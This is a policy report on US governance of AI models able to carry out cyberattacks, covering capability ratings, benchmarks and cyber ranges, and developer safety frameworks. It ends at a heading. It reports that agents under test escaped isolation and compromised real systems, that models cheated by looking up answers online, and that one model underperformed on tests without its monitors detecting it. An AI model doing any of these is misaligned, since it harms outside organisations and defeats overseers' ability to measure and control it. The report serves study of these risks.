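# Rules for AI Models That Can Carry Out Cyberattacks: Who Decides, How Models Would Be Rated, and How to Tell Whether a Policy Is Forming

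## What existing rules cover and what they leave open

Some AI models can find weaknesses in computer systems and use them to break in. Rules for such models have to settle who decides that a model is dangerous in this way, how they measure the danger, and what the decision means for the company that built the model and the people who want to use it. In the United States, criminal law punishes people who break into computers, export law governs technology that leaves the country, and Executive Order 14409 of June 2, 2026 set up a secret federal test of models' cyber abilities with a voluntary review attached. No public federal rule sets the level of capability at which a model starts to receive special treatment.

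### The capability and who can reach it

Offensive cyber capability is what a model can do, alone or with a user, towards breaking into, disrupting or taking data from computer systems. The skills involved vary in difficulty. One is finding a flaw. For example, a program might copy a message from the internet into a fixed space in memory without checking that it fits, and a model reading the code notices the missing check. Turning the flaw into a working attack (an "exploit") is harder. It takes a message whose overflowing part makes the machine run the attacker's instructions, and the message has to get past the protections in modern systems. An intrusion involves more steps. The attacker uses the exploit to get onto a web server, searches it for stored passwords, uses one to log in to a second machine, finds the customer database and copies it out without setting off an alarm. Tech Policy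 Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* gives the discovery or exploitation of software flaws "at scale" as its example of advanced capability. Scale matters because a skilled person can do all of the above to one target, but a model can work through a great many programs at the same time.

Defenders need every one of these skills. A software company that spots the missing check can repair it before an attack. A working exploit persuades a busy maintainer that the flaw is real and should be fixed before others, and security firms carry out whole intrusions against clients who hire them. The two uses differ in whether the user has permission, which a model often cannot tell from a request. They also differ in timing, since an attacker can use a flaw the day a model finds it, while a defender still has to write, test and install the repair. The White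 House's June order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, accordingly directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including, where appropriate, the same models that the federal test singles out.

Governments have long had to deal with technology that has both civilian and military uses. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, compares advanced models with sensors, lasers and avionics, whose export many states control together under an agreement called the Wassenaar Arrangement. The comparison is limited because a laser must be physically shipped, whereas a model can reach people in two ways that leave its developer with very different amounts of control.

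Most people use the strongest models through a service that runs on computers the developer controls. As the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* describes it, the user sends a prompt over the internet and gets an answer back, but never sees the model's weights or source code. Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and whoever holds them can run the model. A developer that keeps the weights to itself can filter requests, train the model to refuse dangerous ones, check who owns an account, and cut off anyone who misuses the model. It can also close the service, as Anthropic did with two models in June 2026 after the Commerce Department ordered it to keep foreign nationals away from them. These measures fail for an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download. The holder can run it privately, retrain it so that it stops refusing, and pass on copies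 that neither the developer nor a government can recall.

Export law applies more clearly to sharing a model's weights than to answering prompts. According to the Harvard Law Review essay, giving a foreigner the weights is probably a transfer of technology, but treating the answer to a prompt as one is a considerable stretch.

People in this field use "classification" in two senses. In the order's phrase "classified benchmarking process", "classified" means that the government keeps the test secret under national security rules. When an export lawyer classifies a product, however, they find its place on a published list of controlled goods, which is a kind of rating. "Capability rating" is a clearer name for placing a model in a category by its measured offensive cyber capability, so that "classified" can be kept for "secret". Classification guidance, meaning an official text on how to rate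 models, who rates them, on what evidence and with what consequences, could be public or could itself be classified.

### Six kinds of instrument

An American rule about these models could take any of six forms. The table runs from the strongest to the weakest.

| Instrument | Who makes it | Who can change or end it | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | Congress, with the president's signature or over a veto | Congress; a court, if the statute breaches the Constitution | Prosecutors, agencies and, where the statute allows, private parties who sue |
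| Regulation | An agency, using power that a statute gives it | The agency, by making a new rule; Congress; a court, if the agency exceeded its power | The agency, and prosecutors where a breach is a crime |
| Executive order | The president | Any sitting president, with a signature; Congress; a court | The president, who commands the agencies |
| Agency guidance | An agency | The agency, often with little formal procedure | Nobody directly, though companies treat it as a forecast of how the agency will act |
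| Voluntary agreement | The government and the companies that sign | Any party, by leaving | The parties themselves |
| Company policy | The developer | The developer | The developer |

Export control illustrates the upper rows of the table. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by Congress's audit office, explains that the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the president regulate exports, mainly through the Commerce Department. Commerce writes the detailed regulations and keeps a list of controlled items, and its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the system. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026), a law firm alert, reports that the chip-equipment maker Applied Materials and its Korean subsidiary agreed in February 2026 to pay about $252 million, the statutory maximum, over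 unlicensed shipments.

A president can use an executive order to direct agencies, but an order that imposes a duty on a private company must rest on power that Congress granted or, more rarely, on the president's own constitutional power. The next president can cancel the order on the first day in office.

A prominent recent voluntary agreement is the accord that President Trump and the heads of leading AI companies announced at the White House on September 29, 2026. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) lists independent audits and protections against unintended system access among its terms, along with a plan for a ten-person board to oversee AI safety. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that six firms signed and that the terms also include internal controls and oversight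 by company boards. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarizes the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The White House is considering whether to turn the accord into binding regulation, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Until it does, a signatory that skipped an audit would be breaking a promise to the president, which may have political consequences, but the government could not enforce that promise in court.

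A developer's own policy has the least legal force, but it usually applies first because the developer has the model before any official does.

### What stood before June 2026

The oldest relevant rule is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, 18 U.S.C. 1030, a federal law that Congress passed in the 1980s. Among other things, it makes it a crime to enter a computer without authorization and obtain information from it, or to intentionally damage a computer by knowingly sending code. Attempts are also crimes. Guilt depends on what a person did, to whose computer, and with what permission, so a prosecutor doesn't need to show that the defendant used an AI model, or which one. Somebody who breaks into a hospital's computers with a model's help is as guilty as somebody who wrote the attack by hand.

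The statute covers misuse broadly, but it does not address what to do with a capable model that nobody has yet misused. A developer does not enter anyone's computer merely by training or releasing such a model. The statute also requires a guilty state of mind, so it is hard to apply when a model working on its own breaks into a system that no human meant it to touch. The June 2026 order does not change any of this. In section 4, the president told the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, under this statute and those on identity fraud and wire fraud, but creating new offences would have required Congress.

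Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on October 30, 2023, came closer to a rating. It defined "dual-use foundation models" as large general-purpose models that could pose a serious risk to security, such as those that enable powerful offensive cyber operations by automatically finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. A model could meet the definition even if its developer had added safeguards against misuse. Biden used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War statute on industrial supply, to require developers to report their training plans and safety test results to the government. But in practice, the reporting requirement depended on how much computing went into training, with a provisional threshold of 10^26 operations, which was easy to count but only loosely related to hacking skill.

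President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, by signing Executive Order 14148. The Congressional Research Service notes that some tasks in the 2026 order resemble those in the revoked order, but it sees a shift in emphasis from making AI systems themselves safe to protecting them and the country from attack.

The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published in the last days of the Biden administration, had a messier end. It chiefly regulated advanced chips, but it also created the first export category for model weights, number 4E091 on the control list. According to the BIS summary, the category covered certain advanced closed-weight models with civilian and military uses, so it excluded weights already published for anyone to download. Coverage again depended on the amount of computing used in training. Because this was export law, a developer would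 have needed a licence to send the weights abroad, but there was no comparable check on offering the model to Americans.

In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying with the Diffusion Rule, Commerce issued a press release about rescinding it. The department had instructed its staff not to enforce the rule, but the web version of the release described it as "announcing" a rescission, while the PDF described it as "initiating" one. Many accounts, including the Harvard Law Review essay, say Commerce rescinded the rule that month. GAO concluded a year later that the rule was still legally in effect because Commerce had not gone through the procedure for removing a regulation. GAO also found that the decision not to enforce was itself a rule, which Commerce should have submitted to Congress, where members have a special 60-day procedure for disapproving rules.

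The formal rescission came only on November 19, 2026, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a regulation mostly about foreign data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, confirms that the rescission removed category 4E091. The change took effect immediately, but BIS is accepting comments until January 19, 2027. For eighteen months, federal regulations required a licence for the weights of some of the most advanced models, while BIS had promised not to enforce the requirement. The export list now has no category for weights, though BIS can still impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter, as it did to Anthropic in June.

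The November rule uses "Super Intelligence" or "SI" where older texts use "artificial intelligence". A September 2026 executive order told agencies to switch terms and gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*). The new term is another name for AI and does not refer to a more capable class of models.

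The Commerce Department's standards agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to major new models before and after release. The part of the agency that tests models is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The agreements gave the government technical knowledge it could not easily have gained otherwise. But they were voluntary and left out other leading developers, and the Congressional Research Service notes that they did not provide for public transparency about the testing.

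### The gap as of December 2026

The United States now has a working process for deciding which models are too capable at hacking for ordinary release, though it had almost no such process in May 2026. Under the June order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's signals intelligence service, decides whether a model is a "covered frontier model", meaning one that meets a threshold of cyber capability in a classified test. The order also required officials to design a framework through which developers could volunteer their models for review. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported its completion in August.

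First, the existing rules lack a threshold that outsiders can read. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, found that the White House would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen it or when companies would use it. A month later, CBS News reported that the framework was still hidden, in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. On October 13, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, still listed the choice of covered models among the things nobody had explained. The government may share its assessments with developers at its discretion, but a company that has not received one, or a hospital deciding whether to rely on a model, cannot tell which side of the threshold the model falls on.

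No federal statute requires developers to have their models rated. State laws and the European Union's AI Act impose other duties, but the June order creates none for developers, and section 3(c) bars officials from treating its testing provisions as authority for compulsory licensing or preclearance. Breaking Defense (2026) says, however, that developers cannot opt out of the NSA's benchmarking. That seems right for a model already on sale, which the agency can test like any other customer. It is harder to see how the NSA could test an unreleased model if its developer declined to hand it over, and the Congressional Research Service warns of this gap in coverage if major developers do not participate.

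A developer that thinks the NSA has misjudged its model has no published way to appeal either. The order describes none, and under section 5(c), a clause found in most executive orders, it creates no right enforceable against the government. The developer might still sue under another law. The secret framework may contain a procedure for objections, but a company that has not seen the framework cannot plan for it.

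The government can still influence releases. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026), another law firm's note, cites reports that the administration asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 in stages, starting with a smaller group of users. Axios' *AI+ Government* newsletter called the pattern a "shadow AI policy", made case by case without clear rules. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) calls the framework voluntary "in name only". That is too strong as a reading of the order's text, since a developer can decline the review without violating the order. It is more persuasive as a description of how a company must weigh the decision, because the officials asking it to volunteer belong to the same administration that forced Anthropic to act in June.

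## How a model's offensive cyber capability is measured

The NSA keeps its test secret, but other testers publish enough to show how such a test works and how much the result depends on the setup. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has tracked the hacking ability of AI models since 2023. CAISI does similar work in the United States, and developers report their own results in "system cards", the safety documents they publish with a new model. The tests range from exam questions, which cost almost nothing, to simulated company networks that take months to build.

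### Exam questions, puzzles and known flaws

The simplest test is a set of questions about computer security. A high score shows that the model knows the terms and standard techniques, though it may be unable to apply them to a machine that behaves unexpectedly. *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025) found that the leading models of the time got about 70% on knowledge questions, but only 20% to 40% in contests where they had to attack and defend systems over many steps. Models have become much better at multi-step work since then, so those percentages are out of date, but a quiz is still a poor way to tell which model could carry out an attack.

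In a capture-the-flag puzzle, the tester builds a small system with a flaw in it and hides a piece of text, called the flag, where only a successful intruder could read it. Marking is easy because the tester only has to check whether the model produced the flag. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes 70 short tasks of this general kind, graded by the experience a person would need. Of these, 18 suit people with a technical background but little security knowledge, 25 suit those with one to three years in security, 19 need three to ten years, and 8 need more than ten. No model could complete the expert tasks before April 2025. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that, a year later, the Anthropic model succeeded on them 73% of the time.

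Solving a puzzle is evidence of one skill in isolation. The model also starts with a large hint, because the puzzle is sure to have a solution and a small system has few places to look for it.

To compare models over time, the institute converts results on its short tasks into a "time horizon", the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. A task's length is the time a human expert would need to do it. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, an earlier Anthropic model, the horizon was 16 minutes. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives a February 2026 estimate that the best models' horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, and two models that spring exceeded the trend. The human times are uncertain, because the institute timed experts on a little over a third of the tasks and estimated the rest.

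Tests built on known flaws use real software. The tester gives the model an old version of a program and a description of a flaw that the maintainers have since repaired, then asks for a working exploit. ExploitBench, a public test from Carnegie Mellon University, has 41 such flaws, all in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. It awards partial credit for milestones on the way to full control of the target program. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports a joint run in July on Kimi K3, a Chinese model whose developer, Moonshot AI, was about to publish the weights. Kimi K3 scored 32% and never reached the last milestone, while the most capable models reached it for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

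Another public test, ExploitGym, is larger and stricter. It has 869 challenges drawn from ordinary programs, V8 and the core of the Linux operating system, and it gives no credit for partial progress.

A model that does well on these tests can do the difficult engineering that turns a known flaw into an attack, which makes it dangerous to any organisation that hasn't yet installed the fix. But the model is given a flaw that somebody else found, so the tests don't measure whether it can find flaws itself. ExploitBench also tests one component of a browser, without all the protections that surround it on a user's computer.

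### Flaws that nobody knew about

A "zero-day" is a flaw that the maintainers don't yet know about and so have had no days to repair. Testers measuring whether a model can find zero-days have no list of correct answers to check against. The security company Irregular has built a set of 226 challenges, called FrontierCyber, from current off-the-shelf software and hardware with no planted flaws. Each challenge gives the model a goal that the tester can check, such as altering a text message on an up-to-date phone without the proper permission. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, solved 86 of the challenges, against 34 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any of the seven in the hardest group.

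Irregular sorts the challenges by predicted difficulty, but the predictions were rough. Astra solved 63% of the "Easy" challenges, 30% of the "Medium" ones and 39% of the "Hard" ones. Sol's success rate rose slightly from Easy to Hard. People are evidently not very good at predicting which tasks will be difficult for a model, which is a problem for anyone who wants to set a threshold by choosing tasks that look hard.

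OpenAI's own security experts went further, testing Astra on a browser and the core of an operating system. They could supervise it for safety but were not allowed to give it ideas or steer its research. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra produced a working attack on the operating system within 12 hours. Its attack on the browser took 29 hours, but the experts then found that the tested version lacked some of the protections in the public release. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt its attack to that release.

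These findings seem to conflict with Irregular's. OpenAI describes its targets as hardened, meaning their makers have added strong protections, whereas Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. The difference matters because OpenAI's highest risk level depends on attacks against hardened systems. The results may differ because OpenAI's tests involved more effort. OpenAI let Astra use the web and run up to 64 helper agents at once, while Irregular kept its tests off the public internet. The two may also define "hardened" differently. Outsiders can't determine the reason because OpenAI withholds the product names and configurations to protect systems that may still have the flaws.

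Success on such a test is very strong evidence that a model is skilled at finding flaws, because it could not have read the answer anywhere. Failure is harder to interpret than failure on a puzzle, because the target may have no flaw that anyone could find.

### Simulated networks

Testers imitate a whole intrusion with a "cyber range", a simulated network that the model has to work through by itself. The most widely reported range is AISI's The Last Ones, which has about 20 machines and a 32-step route from first access to control of the whole network. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to finish it. It usually gives a model ten attempts, each with up to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes).

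Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of its 10 attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average. In the July test, Kimi K3 finished in 1 of its 10 attempts and reached step 17 on average, according to UK AISI and CAISI. The most capable American models averaged 28.5 steps.

Unlike The Last Ones, Zero Energy, the institute's hardest range so far, has no route that its designers put there on purpose. It imitates the office network of a company doing sensitive commercial research and has stronger security controls. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI spent five months on it with the security firm SpecterOps, and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on December 1, reports that GPT-6 Astra got through in all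 11 of its completed runs and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours and $168 of computing per run.

Some news coverage compared the newer model's fastest run, a little over five hours, with the five months it took to build the network. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) rightly objects that building a network and breaking into it are different tasks. The build time doesn't show how long human attackers would have needed.

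Neither range had a security team watching. In a company that has one, a clumsy step can set off an alarm, and someone then disconnects the machine and changes the passwords. In The Last Ones, the model could set off any number of alarms without consequence. Zero Energy had automated controls, but nobody responded to what the models did. Ranges like these can therefore overstate the danger to a well-run company, perhaps by a lot. In Irregular's short tasks on evading detection, Astra succeeded 52% of the time and Sol 51%, although Astra was far ahead on longer attack scenarios. This is limited evidence, but if the pattern holds more widely, models have quickly become better at breaking in and barely better at evading detection, which the ranges don't test.

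A mistake in the set-up also gave the models more initial access to Zero Energy's internal systems than AISI intended. They had no passwords, but they began roughly where an attacker would be after gaining a first foothold. The next version will test the two starting points separately. In other respects, the range may have been harder than a real network, or at least different. It was smaller than most company networks and had no real users, so the models had less to search but also fewer ways to break in.

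### Trials with people

The tests described so far give the model a goal and leave it to work alone, but a criminal might work alongside it. To measure how much a model helps, a tester would recruit people with similar skills, give the model to a random half of them, leave the rest with ordinary search tools, and count how many in each group complete an attack on a practice system. Researchers call the difference between the groups "uplift".

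For models that people use as assistants, how much the model helps its users is arguably the measurement that matters most to a rule-maker. A model can score well on puzzles and add little to what a search engine already offers, or score badly and still save a professional weeks of work. But a trial to measure this takes long enough that a newer model may be out before it ends. Its result also holds only for the sort of person who took part, because a model that greatly helps beginners may be of little use to experts, or the reverse.

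Such trials are hard to find in cyber. OpenAI mentions laboratory uplift studies in its assessment of biological risk, but its cyber assessment of Astra relied on automated tests and expert-led work in which people could not help the model. AISI's closest published project is a framework for measuring how much text-based models can help with three fraud and cybercrime scenarios.

Testing models without human help probably makes some look safer than they are. OpenAI notes that in ordinary AI-assisted vulnerability research, a person points the model at promising code and pulls it out of dead ends. Models often fail a range at a single step. For instance, the first version of Mythos Preview failed Cooling Tower, AISI's range for industrial equipment, because it got stuck in the office part of the network. A competent human partner might have got it past that point.

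Even a good trial would measure what people can do, which may differ from what they will do. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported in September that software makers had been issuing patches at record rates since June, but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. Safeguards may be working, criminals may be slow to change their habits, or victims may not have noticed the attacks yet.

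### The choices behind a score

Elicitation is a tester's use of tools, prompts and repeated attempts to draw out a model's full ability. Weak elicitation gives a score that is too low, and readers can't tell this from the score alone.

A model needs software around it (a "scaffold") that lets it run commands, keep notes and recover from errors. *CAIBench* found that matching the right scaffold to the right model could change results in attack-and-defence contests by a factor of up to 2.6, which is enough to reverse the ranking of two models.

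A computing budget limits how long the model can keep working. AISI caps its time-horizon tests at 2.5 million tokens per task so that it can compare new models with old ones, and it acknowledges that the cap understates what the new ones can do. GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model from spring 2026, solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt with the cap, and all six on every attempt without it. On The Last Ones, models were still improving when they reached 100 million tokens. According to AISI, a run that long costs about $85 for two of Anthropic's models and $46 for GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, so a serious attacker could afford more computing than the testers allowed.

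The number of attempts a model gets can greatly affect its measured success. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^n. A model that succeeds in 10% of attempts has a 0.9^10, or about 35%, chance of failing ten times in a row, so it has about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts.

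| Success rate per attempt | At least once in 4 attempts | In 10 attempts | In 30 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 10% | 26% |
| 10% | 34% | 65% | 96% |
| 30% | 76% | 97% | over 99% |

One complete run in ten, like Kimi K3's, is therefore a poor result for a tool that has to be reliable but quite a good one for an attacker who can try again. Ten tries at GLM-5.2's price would cost about $460. Failing all ten attempts also doesn't prove that a model can't do the task, because a model with a 25% success rate would fail all ten about 6% of the time.

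Real attempts are less independent than the formula assumes. A model that lacks a necessary skill will fail at the same step every time, and a failed attack on a guarded network may alert the defenders to the next one. Still, a published score means little unless the tester reports how many attempts lie behind it. Astra's results in Irregular's ten long attack scenarios could be reported as an average success rate of 59% or as nine of the ten solved at least once.

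Most of the results above come from models with their safeguards switched off, so they show what a model could do for somebody who gets round the safeguards, steals the weights or has special permission. They don't show what an ordinary customer can get, and AISI says its Zero Energy results do not reflect public use. The difference between what these two groups can get may be large for a model that runs on its developer's computers, but it is small for an open-weight model because users can train the refusals away. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks in the joint test.

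Leaving safeguards on can also understate a model's capability if refusals are scored as failures. In its biology tests, OpenAI therefore also calculates a score that counts every refusal as a correct answer. On one set of questions, this raised Astra's score from 63% to 90%. A model might also do badly on purpose. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could underperform on tests without the monitors detecting it. The experiment doesn't show that Astra does this unprompted, but it gives testers a reason to read the record of each run instead of relying on the final score.

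Scores can also be too high, because the text a model learns from may include the answers to a public test. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports a score of 100% on ExploitBench, but the company distrusted that result. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different published flaw in the same software and used that to get in. OpenAI built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws that had only recently become public. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* gives a score of 39.0% on that version. Some of the drop may come from harder flaws, but leaked answers probably explain much of it.

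A model with internet access can also look up the answers during the test. CAISI examined records of models working on Cybench, a public set of 40 puzzles, and found three cases in which OpenAI's GPT-5 had solved a puzzle by finding a solution online. In July 2026, AISI reported some form of cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. ExploitGym now keeps its challenges offline and uses a second AI model to check that each attack used the intended flaw.

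Grading errors can also understate a model's ability. OpenAI found that the public grader for SEC-bench Pro, a test that uses 183 flaws in browser software, could not reliably trace a crash to its cause, so even a perfect model could not get full marks.

Finally, a score applies only to the version of the model that was tested. Between April and May, AISI received a newer version of Mythos Preview under the same name. The first version had finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts and had never finished Cooling Tower. The newer version finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10.

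### When a test becomes too easy

A test is saturated when the best models all score close to the maximum. It can still show that a new model has at least the ability the test covers, but not how much more ability the model has or which of two strong models is more dangerous. The second failure is worse for a rule with a threshold, because officials could keep applying the test faithfully even though it no longer separated more dangerous models from less dangerous ones.

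Cyber tests now saturate within months. By September 2026, OpenAI had retired its capture-the-flag puzzles and another older test as too easy. Between July and September, ExploitBench went from being hard to being useless for testing the best models. AISI's time horizons no longer work for the most capable models, because Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks every time, even under the token cap. Without the cap, success rates are too high for the institute to calculate a horizon. The first complete run of The Last Ones came in April. By July, UK AISI and CAISI could list four public closed-weight models that had completed it, and Kimi K3 brought the total to five.

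Two models solved Zero Energy the first time AISI ran it, although it was meant to remain a useful test for longer. A range that the newest model beats in 12 out of 12 runs can measure that model's successor only by speed and cost. AISI describes the result as a lower bound on the models' ability. It plans to add ranges with active defenders, which would help with both saturation and realism.

Tests on real software stay useful longer because nobody knows in advance how many flaws remain. FrontierCyber still had 140 unsolved challenges after Astra. But these tests are expensive to run, and each success leaves the tester with an undisclosed and dangerous flaw to report to the software's maintainers.

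### The case for and against a secret test

Keeping the NSA's test classified makes measurement more accurate, because developers can't train on its tasks, whether by accident or to improve their scores. Astra's fall from 100% to 39.0% gives some idea of how much this can matter. CAISI found something similar with GLM-5.2. Its developer placed the model's coding ability between two of Anthropic's newer models, but it did significantly worse than an older Anthropic model on a software test that CAISI had written and kept free of leaked answers.

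Secrecy also lets a tester use real targets. Irregular and OpenAI both withheld technical details because the flaws that Astra found may still exist in systems people use. An intelligence agency could also test models against copies of government networks, or against flaws it hasn't disclosed. Publishing those tasks would show attackers where to look for flaws.

Safety is only a limited argument for closed facilities, because isolation is what keeps agents away from real systems, and it doesn't require secrecy. During a run of ExploitGym, AI agents being tested at OpenAI broke out and compromised systems belonging to another company, Hugging Face. Martin reports that models from Google, Anthropic and Meta also reached real systems during security tests over the summer. AISI is a government body, and its agents still took sustained, unapproved action against real people and organisations during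 a routine cyber test. The institute published an account of the incident, so other testers could learn from it.

The main drawback of secrecy is that outsiders can't find the mistakes, and even careful testers make them. OpenAI could identify and report the fault in SEC-bench Pro because the grader was public. Readers can allow for the extra access in the Zero Energy result because AISI disclosed it. A classified test will have faults too, and a developer that gets a surprising result has no way to tell whether its model is unusually capable or someone misconfigured a server. Outsiders also can't tell whether the test has saturated, which can happen even when the tasks are private. OpenAI reports that Astra, given four attempts at each challenge, solved 99.2% of SRE-Bench, whose 262 challenges come from privately written programs.

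Experts with security clearances could review the classified test. They would catch some errors, especially if they did not work for the office that wrote it. Their review would do less to support comparisons between laboratories, which revealed the disagreement over hardened targets.

The arguments for keeping the test tasks secret are persuasive, but those for keeping the method secret are much less so. OpenAI has an internal test of 22 challenges, 21 of which use flaws the software's maintainers didn't know about. It withholds the names of the software but publishes the number of challenges, the general type of each target and the score, which was 10 for Astra and 1 for Sol. The NSA could release the same kind of information, along with the computing budget, the number of attempts and whether safeguards were on, without revealing any of the tasks.

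## How developers rate and restrict their own models

A model's first capability rating usually comes from its developer, which can test the model before the NSA or anyone else sees it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a safety framework describing the dangerous abilities the company looks for and what it promises to do about them. These frameworks are voluntary, and the companies rewrite them often. A company can also restrict a model for reasons outside its framework, as Anthropic did in April 2026.

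### Three frameworks

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, in its April 2025 version, is the closest to a capability rating because it has named levels, which for cybersecurity are High and Critical. A High model removes "existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". It might do so by carrying out whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets or automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice. A Critical model can find and exploit zero-days of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems, using tools but no human help. A model also counts as Critical if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a broad goal.

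OpenAI promises not to deploy a model rated High until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. For a model rated Critical, it also requires safeguards during development, even if it doesn't plan to release the model. A model this capable could do damage from inside the company, as OpenAI learned when agents it was testing broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI bases its ratings on automated tests and closer study by experts. A Safety Advisory Group of OpenAI leaders recommends safeguards, the chief executive or a delegate decides, and a board committee can overrule that decision.

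On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, a conclusion it had reached the night before. Its earlier models had reached only the High level, according to Tarre's *OpenAI says Astra may hit critical cyber threshold* (2026). "Cannot rule out" is an easier standard to meet than proof that a model fits the definition, so uncertainty made the company more cautious.

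By August 18, OpenAI had paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and reward, while it strengthened its safeguards. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that it was also tightening the isolation, network access and permissions of its research systems. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company was rewriting the framework too. OpenAI had defined the Critical level well before any of its models approached it, and the rules needed revision as soon as one did. The company released Astra in September, which under its own rules meant it judged the remaining risk acceptable.

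Under the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework, a model reaches the "critical capability level" for cyber if it gives attackers enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale. Judging this requires estimates of who would use the model, how many more attacks they would carry out and how much damage would result, which test scores can't measure directly. The process starts with early-warning tests, followed by a broader analysis of the model's abilities and an explicit decision on whether the risk is acceptable (Google DeepMind, 2025).

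Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, last updated in April 2026 as version 3.1, groups cyber with other kinds of misuse. It provides for "security mitigations", which protect the weights from theft, and "deployment mitigations", which limit what users can do. Before general release, the company prepares a safety case, an argument that it has reduced severe risks to an acceptable level. According to ConductAtlas' *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*, a third-party summary, a corporate governance body has to approve this case. A review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, considers the new version an improvement but calls its governance section "thin" and criticizes its reliance on internal judgment.

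Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has changed the most. The 2023 original tied levels of capability to required protections, and Anthropic promised to pause development if it could not put those protections in place in time. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, describes a substantial rewrite on February 24, 2026, that dropped the company's unilateral commitment to pause. Anthropic had revised the policy four more times by July. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) relies heavily on risk reports and sets rules for publishing, redacting and externally reviewing them.

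The policy had no formal threshold for cyber abilities through version 2.2, which Anthropic adopted in May 2025. It listed cyber operations as an ability that needed more study and mentioned tiered access as a possible response.

| Developer | Cyber ability that matters | What follows | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | High: removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks. Critical: exploits zero-days in many hardened systems without human help | High: safeguards before release. Critical: safeguards during development as well | Chief executive, advised by the Safety Advisory Group; a board committee can overrule |
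| Google DeepMind | Enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale | Protection of the weights; an approved safety case before general release | A corporate governance body |
| Anthropic | No formal threshold through version 2.2 | Risk reports and outside review under version 3.4; restrictions on particular models | Chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer, under version 2.2 |

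A second OpenAI document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, uses a different definition. It describes the risk of "cyber offense" partly as "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors", which closely follows the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. This definition describes a kind of harm but doesn't set a level of ability that a tester could check.

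### From Mythos Preview to Mythos 5.2

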